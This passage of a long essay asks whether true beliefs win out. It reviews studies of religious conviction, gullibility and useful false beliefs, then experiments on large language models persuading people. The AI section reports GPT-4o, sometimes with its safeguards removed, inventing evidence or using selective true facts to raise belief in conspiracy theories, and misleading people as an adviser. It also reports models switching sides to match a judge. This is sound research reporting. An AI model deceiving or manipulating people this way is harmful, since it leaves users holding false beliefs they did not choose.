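In the first study, participants completed 25 sentences by choosing "thinks" or "believes". Ten sentences were religious (that Jesus died for human sins) and 15 were matter-of-fact (that Brazil is in South America). In the second, participants filled the gap with any word they liked. The third used pairs of short stories that ended in the same claim. In one pair, Kerry refuses aspirin because her medical school teaches that it doesn't cure headaches, and Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is the cure. Participants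 then chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure.

The table shows how strongly people tended to prefer "believe", or its local counterpart, for the religious cases. The numbers are regression coefficients, and zero means no preference.

| Country | Choosing a verb | Supplying a word | Same claim in two stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
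| Thailand | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vanuatu | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Ghana | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Every result was statistically significant except the last one for Ghana, though the story results for China and Vanuatu were only barely significant. The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. If "believe" expressed uncertainty, participants should have used it more for obscure facts than for famous ones, and they didn't. They also weren't using it to signal their own disagreement, since the devout Christians in Ghana and Vanuatu used it even more for Christian claims than for those of another religion.

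So people in several cultures do talk about religious convictions differently. This is weaker evidence that the convictions work differently, because the studies didn't measure whether anyone acted on a claim or gave it up. In Terry's story, for example, she turns down aspirin whenever her friends offer it, even when she has a headache. Her conviction guides what she does outside church, as a factual belief would, but participants still tended to say that she "believes". They may have chosen that verb because of where she got the idea, or because they habitually use it for anything a church teaches.

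The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne reject Van Leeuwen's distinction. In the abstract of their reply, which Coyne posted on Why Evolution Is True (*I’m a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry*, 2015), they argue that the distinction contradicts a large amount of data on religiously motivated behaviour, and that religious people mostly mean what they profess. Their examples include the September 11 hijackers, who prepared their bodies for the virgins they expected to meet in paradise. They add that irrational beliefs in general typically resist refutation. A gambler who trusts his system also explains away his losses, but he is betting his own money, so his belief isn't make-believe.

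Van Leeuwen, in *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics*, answers that this leaves room only for people who pretend to believe and people who would die for their beliefs, when most religious people are neither. His rough calculation starts from surveys suggesting that perhaps half of the world's 1.6 billion Muslims, including about 400 million men, say the Qur'an should be read literally. If even 5% of those men factually believed that martyrs go straight to paradise, there would be 20 million potential suicide bombers. In 2014, the worst year on record at the time, there were 545 suicide attacks.

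The calculation shows that very few believers resemble the hijackers, but not that the rest lack factual beliefs about paradise. A man can be certain that martyrs are rewarded and also that a suicide bomber is a murderer rather than a martyr. He may also be afraid, or unwilling to leave his children. Smokers who don't quit still know that smoking kills. More generally, the philosopher Neil Levy argues in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) that what a doctrine claims often explains why believers don't act on it, without assuming that they hold it with a special attitude. For instance, someone who thinks that God heals whomever he chooses has no reason to stop seeing a doctor. Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, also holds that the difference lies in content.

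The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry and Coyne accept that Van Leeuwen's account may describe "a certain kind of liberal churchgoer", and Van Leeuwen, in *Response Overview*, accepts that people take several attitudes to religious ideas. He and his colleagues also suggest that many people in Ghana, where people commonly talk about spirits, may hold religious ideas in a matter-of-fact way. The same could be true in eastern Congo.

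In several of the cases described earlier, beliefs guided people well outside ritual. The Xhosa destroyed their grain, some Millerites left their crops in the fields, and beer sellers in North Kivu spent money on extra stock. Van Leeuwen's distinction is more plausible for doctrines that have no bearing on farming, trade or medicine. His distinction is also hard to reconcile with the idea that belief in moralizing gods helped societies grow, because such a belief can stop a trader from cheating only if it guides him at the market as well as in the temple.

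### Whether people are gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not easily fooled, although the sincerity of religious belief might suggest that they will believe almost anything. If listeners accepted whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. People therefore compare a claim with what they already think, ask for reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Attempts at mass persuasion tend to achieve less than their funders hope. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and concluded that the best estimate of the campaigns' effect on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero.

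Mercier explains why false ideas are common anyway by pointing out that people do little about many of them. In 2016 a story spread online that Democratic politicians were running a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. One man took it literally enough to go there with a rifle to free the children. Others who endorsed the story left the restaurant one-star reviews, which is much less than people would normally do if they thought children were being held there. Mercier concludes that most of them had accepted the story without connecting it to the rest of what they knew or did.

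Harmful errors are harder for Mercier to explain. For centuries patients paid European doctors to bleed them, which did most of them no good and killed some. Mercier answers that many societies without contact with European medicine also practised bloodletting, so patients were not simply deferring to doctors. The idea that illness is something bad inside the body that should come out appeals to people everywhere. But his explanation still implies that people can accept a dangerous falsehood if it fits their intuitions and the evidence is hard to read.

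The religious cases support a modest version of Mercier's view that people are not gullible. The villagers of Bulambika tested their spell on a goat before they trusted it, and the Nuosu wanted to know whether an egg reading was right. But a test on one goat is weak evidence, and the Nuosu rarely heard about failed predictions. Careful people will still go wrong if they get bad information, so their care doesn't guarantee that true beliefs win out.

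The philosopher Dan Williams gives social pressure a larger role. In *Socially Adaptive Belief* (2021), he argues that people form some beliefs in response to how they unconsciously expect others to react, and others often reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. A member of a strict sect who comes to doubt Noah's flood may lose his friends and his marriage, and he gains nothing practical from being right about ancient geology. It would therefore be in his interest not to look too closely at the evidence.

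An obvious objection is that he could hide his doubts and go on professing the doctrine. Williams replies that pretence is tiring and that people are good at noticing it, so a sincere believer is safer. The evidence for this is thin. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed the similar theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, and knew of no direct evidence for it. In a preliminary study by McKay and others, strangers talked briefly and then chose partners for a game with doubled stakes. They were less likely to choose people who scored high on self-deception.

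Researchers can estimate how much of a professed belief is pretence by paying people to be accurate. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues reported that American Democrats and Republicans gave different answers to factual questions about politics, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap by more than half. Much of the disagreement was therefore insincere, which supports Mercier's view. The rest may consist of the sincere errors that Williams describes, or a few cents may be too little to stop people from showing loyalty to their party.

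### False beliefs that help the person who holds them

In both Mercier's and Williams's accounts, a false belief does its holder no harm or brings a social reward. McKay and Dennett asked whether natural selection has favoured any false beliefs for their own effects. They began by presuming that it hasn't, because animals act on their beliefs and a wrong belief usually leads to a wrong move. To count as an exception, a false belief had to be a real belief, regularly help the believer, and be useful itself rather than a side effect of something else useful.

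This excludes most candidates. A man who gets his flight time wrong and misses a plane that crashes has made a lucky error, which natural selection can't act on. Delusions such as mistaking one's reflection for a stranger come from brain damage. McKay and Dennett also exclude the case of a woman who trembles on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. She doesn't believe she is in danger, although part of her mind reacts as if she were. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this state "alief".

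Useful caution is a more serious candidate, since a bias towards false alarms can save an animal's life, as with the leopard in the grass. But caution doesn't require a false belief. People look both ways before crossing an empty road without believing that a car is coming. Where the bias does produce false beliefs, McKay and Dennett compare them to a smoke detector's false alarms, which result from a useful sensitivity but aren't useful themselves. An oversensitive detector is better than one that misses fires, but one that caught every fire without false alarms would be better still.

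They considered religion a serious candidate because of Dominic Johnson and Jesse Bering's theory that cheating became more dangerous once people had language, since a witness to a theft could tell the whole camp. Anyone who underestimated this danger would do badly, and fear of a watching god would protect him. Suppose that a cheater gains 10 by cheating but loses 100 if exposed, and that the true chance of exposure is 15%. Cheating then loses 5 on average. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% will cheat, while a believer who thinks a god sees everything will refrain. Here belief helps the believer himself, whereas in the earlier example of the trader in a city, it cost the trader money and could spread only through its effects on groups.

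McKay and Dennett hesitated because natural selection could have produced the same restraint more simply, either by making people overestimate the chance of getting caught or by making them cautious while leaving their beliefs accurate. They acknowledged that these simpler routes may not have been available, since evolution works with whatever is already there.

They also thought the evidence was too weak. Johnson had found that societies with moralizing high gods were larger and more likely to have police and taxes, but such a correlation can't show which came first. In the experiments on religious reminders, words about police and juries worked as well as words about God. Bering and colleagues had told some students that a ghost had recently appeared in the testing room, and these students cheated less on a computer task. But nobody had asked them whether they believed in ghosts, so they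 may have felt uneasy without believing anything. The larger studies of coin games since then still don't show that fair players end up better off.

McKay and Dennett accepted only one kind of candidate, positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself or the people one loves. In one study, 95% of people rated their partner above average in intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour, and in another, 86% of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. Such beliefs may keep couples together and parents devoted. The most striking evidence came from men who had had AIDS for about a year in the late 1980s. Those who realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months earlier than those who did not, even after the researchers controlled for age, symptoms and self-reported health.

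That evidence is weaker than McKay and Dennett suggest. Men who accepted death may have sensed a decline that the researchers didn't measure, in which case approaching death caused their realism. McKay and Dennett also cite a study in which women who coped with breast cancer through denial were more likely to avoid a recurrence. But in 2002 Mark Petticrew and colleagues reviewed the research on coping and cancer and found little consistent evidence that a patient's attitude affects survival.

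Even if positive illusions are the only false beliefs that pass this test, that doesn't show that group advantages are rare. McKay and Dennett deliberately set aside beliefs that harm the believer, so belief in a spell would fail their test if it saved the village but harmed the fighter. They also suggest that cultural evolution may have rewarded ancestors who happened on ways of turning their children into "braver, more confident warriors". They still expect natural selection to favour accurate beliefs in general. It rewards only survival and reproduction, they write, but "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

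### Whether success is evidence of truth

If accurate beliefs usually help people survive, one might infer that a belief that has helped people survive is probably accurate. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins argued in 2013 that this inference works for some subjects but not others. Launonen and Visala explain the argument and the replies to it in *Milvian Bridges in Science, Religion, and Theology*.

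Griffiths and Wilkins call the necessary link between a belief's truth and its success a "Milvian Bridge", after the battle of 312 that the emperor Constantine credited to his new Christian faith. His victory would be evidence for Christianity only if its truth had helped him win. If his soldiers won because believing God was with them made them fight harder, they would have won even if that belief was false.

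The point is easy to express in odds. When a belief spreads, the odds that it is true change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of spreading if true / chance of spreading if false)

Suppose that 30% of plants that lower a fever become popular remedies, and 10% of useless plants do. Learning that a plant is popular then triples the odds that it works. Now suppose that a doctrine spreads because it encourages large families, and that such a doctrine has a 5% chance of spreading whether it is true or false. Learning that it has spread then doesn't change the odds that it is true.

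Griffiths and Wilkins think that truth and survival are directly linked for everyday beliefs about predators, food and falling rocks, because people who were wrong about these things tended to die. For scientific beliefs, the link is indirect. Understanding atoms didn't help our ancestors survive, but scientists check their theories with the same everyday reasoning and perception that did. They find no such link for religious beliefs, because whether any gods exist plays no part in the leading explanations of religion.

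The conclusion is that the success of religious beliefs is not evidence for them, not that they are false. McKay and Dennett make the related observation that if belief in an all-powerful god is useful because it restrains selfishness, it would be exactly as useful if such a god existed.

Jonathan Jong and Aku Visala replied in 2014 that Griffiths and Wilkins confuse the causes of a belief with the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry, but experiments later confirmed the structure. Religious ideas may likewise have unreliable origins and still have good arguments behind them. Philosophers test those arguments with the same everyday reasoning that scientists use.

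Taylor Davis answered in 2020 that few believers know any such arguments, and that they learn their religion from the people around them. In his account, cultural selection favours religions that promote cooperation and scientific theories that predict accurately. He points out that schoolchildren in India and the United States both learn that the earth goes round the sun, but most Indians believe in karma and most Americans don't. The Philippines became Christian because Spain colonised it, not because Filipinos independently reached the same conclusions as Europeans.

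Launonen and Visala object that this compares the beliefs of expert scientists with those of ordinary worshippers. Most people also accept climate change on the word of others, and are entitled to because the experts have evidence. They think scientists should be compared with theologians, who argue and criticise one another much as philosophers do. They claim that thinkers in several traditions independently arrived at the idea of a single ultimate source of everything. For the resurrection of Jesus, they cite Gary Habermas's survey of more than 1,400 scholarly publications, about 75% of which favoured at least one argument for the empty tomb.

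Launonen and Visala are right that scientific laypeople also rely on testimony, as do most people who reject divination. The survey of scholars who write about the resurrection is much less persuasive, because those scholars are disproportionately Christian. Launonen and Visala also acknowledge that evidence and argument rarely persuade people to change religion. They rank fields by truth-sensitivity, with the natural sciences at the top and theology, philosophy and ethics at the low end.

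A Christian theologian could also reply that God guides the spread of true belief and human sinfulness resists it. If so, Christianity's truth would be one of the causes of its success. But a Muslim could say the same about Islam, and only people who already accepted the religion would accept the premise. The reply also fits poorly with the geography of belief. Launonen and Visala admit that they cannot explain why sin should have produced so much more disbelief in God in Thailand than in Europe.

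### Where mistaken people pay

Davis's contrast between science and religion suggests that true beliefs have a larger advantage in some fields than in others. The size of the advantage depends largely on who is harmed by a mistake and how soon they learn of it, and it doesn't exactly match labels like "science" and "religion".

Scientists who publish a false result risk having a rival expose it. But journals reward surprising findings, so errors can persist for years. In 2015 a large team, the Open Science Collaboration, repeated 100 psychology experiments. The results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repetitions. This counts against the idea that science removes errors quickly. It also shows that scientists can repeat experiments and let everyone see the results, which theologians can't do with their claims.

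Markets penalise error by leaving mistaken traders with less money, even if those traders never change their minds. The economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,465 American households with brokerage accounts between 1991 and 1996. Those that traded most, presumably because they thought they could pick winners, earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. If that gap lasted for 20 years, an investor who matched the market would end up with about three times as much money as a frequent trader who started with the same amount. Mistaken traders would therefore gradually lose influence over prices. However, new ones keep arriving, and J. Bradford De Long and colleagues showed in a 1990 model that mistaken traders can even earn more than well-informed ones if their errors lead them to take bigger risks.

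A voter's mistakes cost her almost nothing. Suppose a false belief about trade leads her to support a policy that would cost her $1,000, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Her expected loss is a hundredth of a cent, so even mild disapproval from her friends gives her a stronger incentive to change her mind than that loss does. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". If millions of voters make the same mistake, the whole country is worse off, but no single voter could have prevented that by being better informed. She may also never learn that she was wrong, because nobody can see how the economy would have done under the other policy.

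Being wrong about most religious doctrines, such as the Trinity, has no observable consequences for a believer, while disagreeing with the congregation may have serious ones. But some religious beliefs are easier to test. A prophecy with a date gets clearer feedback than most economic policies do, and people who wrongly believe a ritual has made them bulletproof can die, which is worse than any market loss. Political errors can also hurt the people who make them, as when a party's strategists misjudge which districts they can win. Whether a belief is religious or scientific is therefore only a rough guide to whether the truth will win out.

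### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

The September 11 hijackers acted on their convictions, and Boudry and Coyne call those convictions factual beliefs for that reason. Van Leeuwen would not, because evidence could not have changed them, and he prefers the term "extremist credence". Both sides agree about what the hijackers did, so on this point they disagree only about what to call the convictions.

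Whether true beliefs win out depends partly on how "belief" is defined. If a factual belief must by definition give way to evidence, then true factual beliefs will tend to displace false ones wherever good evidence is available, and no discovery about religion could show otherwise. Research would still have to establish how many of people's convictions are of this kind. The definition also affects McKay and Dennett's search for useful false beliefs, since someone who counts the fear on the glass walkway as a belief will find many more than they did.

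Griffiths and Wilkins's critics mostly disagree with them about what entitles a person to believe something, which is a philosophical question that a survey could not answer. Better studies could answer the factual questions of whether fear of a god makes people honest, whether optimism prolongs life, and how much partisan disagreement would remain if payments were larger.

Researchers could also study religious conviction without first agreeing on what to call it. They could take one doctrine with practical consequences, such as a church's teaching that prayer cures illness, and test whether the same people would bet money on it, rely on prayer when nobody was watching and abandon the doctrine when prayer failed. If most people who did one of these things did all three, the distinction between credence and factual belief would be easy to draw. If many relied on prayer in private but kept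 believing in it after it failed, they would fit neither category well.

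## Experiments on AI persuasion for true and false claims

The religious cases can't isolate the effect of truth, because doctrines that differ in truth also differ in their founders, rules and promises. Researchers can come closer with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the same model will usually argue for either side of a question when told to. They can then measure the truth advantage by comparing how far people move towards a true claim and towards a false one.

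In most of these experiments, true claims had little or no advantage over false ones. The advantage was clearest when researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, and when people already felt sure of the right answer.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as one about the assassination of President Kennedy, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept people with ratings between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned each to a conversation in which the model argued for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating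 the theory again.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove its safeguards, and the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. After the model cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory tests, one participant raised their rating from 49 to 99 for the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. In the second experiment, the researchers gave similar instructions to the standard model. In the third, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

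The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the average accuracy of the model's factual claims, from 0 to 100. Another AI model with web search rated the accuracy.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Accuracy when arguing for | Accuracy when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
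| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Told to be accurate | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. The small differences were not statistically significant, and OpenAI's safeguards had almost no effect.

One difference that favours the truth doesn't show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, while 8% of those who heard arguments for it raised their belief by at least that much. Arguments for a theory more often produced small changes. Participants started at about 55, so they had slightly more room to fall than to rise, but this probably explains only a little of the gap.

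Participants also thought the model gave stronger arguments and more new information when it supported the conspiracy theory, and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the one designed to mislead them. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so arguing against one challenged their judgement.

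Conspiracy theories are an imperfect stand-in for false claims, because participants chose the theories themselves and some conspiracy theories turn out to be partly true. If several of the chosen theories were true, the table would understate any truth advantage.

### Misleading with true statements

When the researchers told the model to be accurate, its arguments against conspiracy theories stayed about as effective as before, while its arguments for them lost more than half their effect. Part of this change came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to support the theory, it did not really do so. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory and then turned against it as it brought up accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in the conversations where the model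 failed to comply. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.8, the other 85% must have raised belief by about

(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) / 0.85 ≈ 8.2 points

When the researchers compared only conversations about theories that the model was willing to argue both for and against, its arguments against them still moved people 3.2 points further than its arguments for them. The refusals therefore account for roughly half of the gap between 4.8 and 11.2. The 3.2-point difference only just reached statistical significance, but because the model's claims were equally accurate on both sides, it is good evidence that an honest speaker finds it easier to argue for the truth.

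Even so, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories while saying mostly true things. Psychologists call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For instance, someone could correctly say that NASA probably erased its original data tapes of the first moon landing, but leave out that recordings of the television broadcast survive.

An invented example shows how misleading a selective set of facts can be. Suppose that 20 facts bear on a theory. Five of them each double the odds that it is true, and the other 15 each halve the odds. A listener who starts at even odds and hears all 20 ends at about 1,000 to 1 against the theory. If the same listener hears only the five favourable facts, they end at 32 to 1 in its favour, or 97% confident. People who hear about a diviner's successes but few of the failures make the same mistake, though here the speaker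 selects the facts on purpose.

Listeners could allow for the selection if they knew about it, but participants in the first two experiments thought the model was about equally unbiased whichever side it took. Fact-checkers can't easily help either, since each statement would pass a check. In all three experiments, the model clearly raised belief in conspiracy theories even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, by 8.2 points in the third experiment.

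### Correcting the induced beliefs

After the second rating, the researchers told everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have misled them. They checked that people had understood this, then had them hold a second conversation with an AI that had the full transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 points in the second, ending below its starting level in both.

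The correction shows that a few minutes of persuasion need not leave people attached to a false belief. But this correction was unusually good. It came immediately, from a source people had reason to trust, and addressed exactly what they had heard. Few people who pick up a falsehood from a chatbot will get a correction like this. The researchers also didn't measure belief again later, so they can't tell whether the correction lasted.

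The correction isn't evidence of a truth advantage either, since people may have changed their ratings mainly because the researchers had just told them they had been misled. To test this, the researchers would have had to falsely tell another group that the arguments against their conspiracy theory were lies. If that had raised belief by as much, the authority of the correction would explain its effect better than its truth.

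### Whether people learn which adviser to trust

People often go back to the same chatbot, so they might learn from experience whether to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half right in the first two experiments. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

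The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

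In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that participants had felt unsure about. In the third, which involved 420 students, it was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The third experiment therefore measured how often students gave up a correct answer. Some of these students saw only a one-line hint from the AI instead of having a conversation.

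| Fifth question | Feedback | Switched if the adviser had always been right | Switched if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |
| Same, with a one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Same, with a one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

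With feedback, people trusted an adviser with a good record much more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no statistically significant difference (38% for the good record and 48% for the bad one).

One reason people learned so little without feedback is that the adviser's agreement with them told them nothing. Suppose that an adviser is right on a share *a* of questions and a participant on a share *c*, and that their errors are independent. With two possible answers, they agree with probability

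ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

If the participant is right 80% of the time, an adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 74% of questions, and one who is right 10% of the time will agree on 26%. The participant can therefore spot the bad adviser without seeing the answers. But if the participant is right only half the time, both advisers agree with them on 50% of questions. Jones and colleagues arranged the first four questions so that every participant got two right and two wrong, and the adviser agreed with them twice. Without feedback, people may be better at judging advisers on subjects they know well, but they need advice more on other subjects.

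Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in AI and lose it when they see mistakes. The third experiment suggests that people can also gain trust. After the adviser had given four right answers, it talked 67% of the students who had received feedback out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that had been reliable and then misled them.

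People's stated opinions of the adviser were also a poor guide to whether they followed its advice. In the first experiment, people whose adviser had always been wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still accepted its last answer. They also couldn't tell why it had been wrong. It had been told to mislead them, but they thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation.

### When the truth had an advantage

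Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations to test whether true answers were easier to defend. In each conversation, an AI disagreed with a participant, and the AI's track record could not distort the comparison. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one.

The advantage was larger when people were more confident in their first answer. It was an estimated one percentage point or so for people who were 50% confident, and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Between those two levels of confidence, the AI's estimated chance of changing people's minds fell from 82% to 60% if they were right, but only from 83% to 77% if they were wrong.

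This supports Hugo Mercier's view that people check claims against what they already know. It also helps explain why Costello and colleagues found no advantage for truth in their first two experiments, since they had selected undecided people. But it suggests that truth has the smallest advantage when people know too little to judge, and people often ask a chatbot because they know too little.

Conversation also seems to affect whether true claims persuade more people than false ones. In the early rounds of the third experiment, among students who got no feedback, conversations with the AI persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When it gave only one-line hints, it persuaded 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. A longer argument for a false answer may contain a contradiction that people can notice, while a hint gives them nothing to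 examine. However, students who resisted the false arguments did not trust the AI less afterwards.

Some false answers were hard even for the AI to defend. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day nine, but the researchers told some AI advisers to argue for day five, and these advisers conceded 54% of the time. Across all the experiments, AI advisers conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a wrong answer, and only once in 1,467 conversations when defending a right one. When the researchers left out the conversations that ended in concessions, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the effect of confidence remained.

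In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and compared it with human advisers. On the final question, human advisers persuaded people of the right answer 65% of the time and of the wrong answer 33% of the time. The figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%, a difference that was not quite significant. Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a wrong answer they had rejected at the start, succeeding only 26% of the time. The truth advantage may therefore be smaller when the speaker is an AI, perhaps because people find it harder to argue for something they think is false. But the experiment was too small to establish that the advantage differs.

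Even a 17-point advantage does little to make people more accurate if an AI contradicts them whether they are right or wrong. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Suppose an AI contradicts 100 people who are this confident, 55 of them right and 45 wrong. At the success rates estimated above for people who are 90% confident, 33 would give up a right answer and 35 would give up a wrong one, so the number who are right would rise only from 55 to 57.

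If the AI instead argues for the right answer with everyone, and people who already agree with it don't change their minds, about 90 end up right, compared with 22 if it always argues for the wrong answer. What the AI argues for has a much larger effect than any advantage the truth has in the argument.

### Persuasive models and false claims

A political opinion is not simply true or false, but people can check the factual claims used to defend it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They then checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mainly with another AI model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample, and rated 81% as more accurate than not.

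The models changed people's minds most when the researchers told them to supply plenty of facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

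Training had a similar effect. The researchers trained a model to predict which of several replies would most change a person's mind, and used it to choose what the AI said. In openly released models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would make 22.1 checkable claims in a conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. Conversations in their experiments averaged 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive AI would therefore hear between six and seven false claims instead of about one, and more than three times as many true claims.

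When the researchers gave the same training to models of different sizes, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, more false claims did not predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models that produced facts quickly may simply have made more mistakes.

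This seems to conflict with the results on conspiracy theories, where GPT-4o persuaded people less once it had to be accurate. The results may differ because someone arguing for a tax can find plenty of true points and gains little by making things up, while someone arguing that the moon landing was a hoax soon runs out of true points. The test of fabrication was also weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

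Later work with newer models supports the view that quantity matters more than accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with motivated human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions on British policies by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

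The AI's advantage came largely from speed and length. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Listeners did little to filter out false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). The experiment did not compare true positions with false ones, so it can't measure how much of an advantage a position gains from being true. But it suggests that people rarely notice which supporting facts are wrong when an AI produces dozens of them in about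 14 minutes.

### Arguing for what a model believes

In most of these experiments, the true answer was also the one the model would have given if simply asked. The apparent advantage for true claims might therefore be an advantage for whatever answer the model would give anyway, in which case it would favour false claims wherever that answer was wrong.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of a model's beliefs by using questions with no agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas. They treated a model as having a belief if it kept giving the same answer, even when they reworded the question. Four models then debated in pairs on 145 questions, and a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. All four won more often when they defended what they believed.

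The choice of judge makes this result hard to interpret. When both debaters argued at the same time, the judge's verdicts on a question agreed about 85% of the time, regardless of which models debated and which side each took, so the judge probably had opinions of its own. If it shared the debaters' opinions, as models with similar training might, a debater arguing for its own belief would often be arguing for what the judge already thought. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and usually rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These ratings make it less likely that the debaters won because they argued better for what they believed.

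The models also adapted to their audience. When Carro and colleagues let them choose a side and described a judge who disagreed with them, they often chose the judge's side. Without a description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their own side. An AI that behaved the same way with people would tend to strengthen their existing beliefs, true or false.

### Newer models and lasting effects

OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and they may behave differently. On the questions that Jones and colleagues used with both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, while GPT-5 never conceded. Part of the truth advantage in the earlier experiments came from such concessions, so the advantage may shrink as models follow instructions more closely. But a model that follows instructions closely should also obey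 an instruction to be accurate.

The experiments mostly relied on what people said they believed right after a conversation the researchers had arranged. Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and Jones and colleagues did not pay people for correct answers. Paying people for correct answers shrank the factual disagreements between American partisans, and it might also shrink the changes in belief that people report after talking to an AI.

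Hackenburg and colleagues went further in 2026 by measuring what people did. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. This shows that an AI can affect behaviour as well as survey answers, though giving up a few pence is a small commitment.

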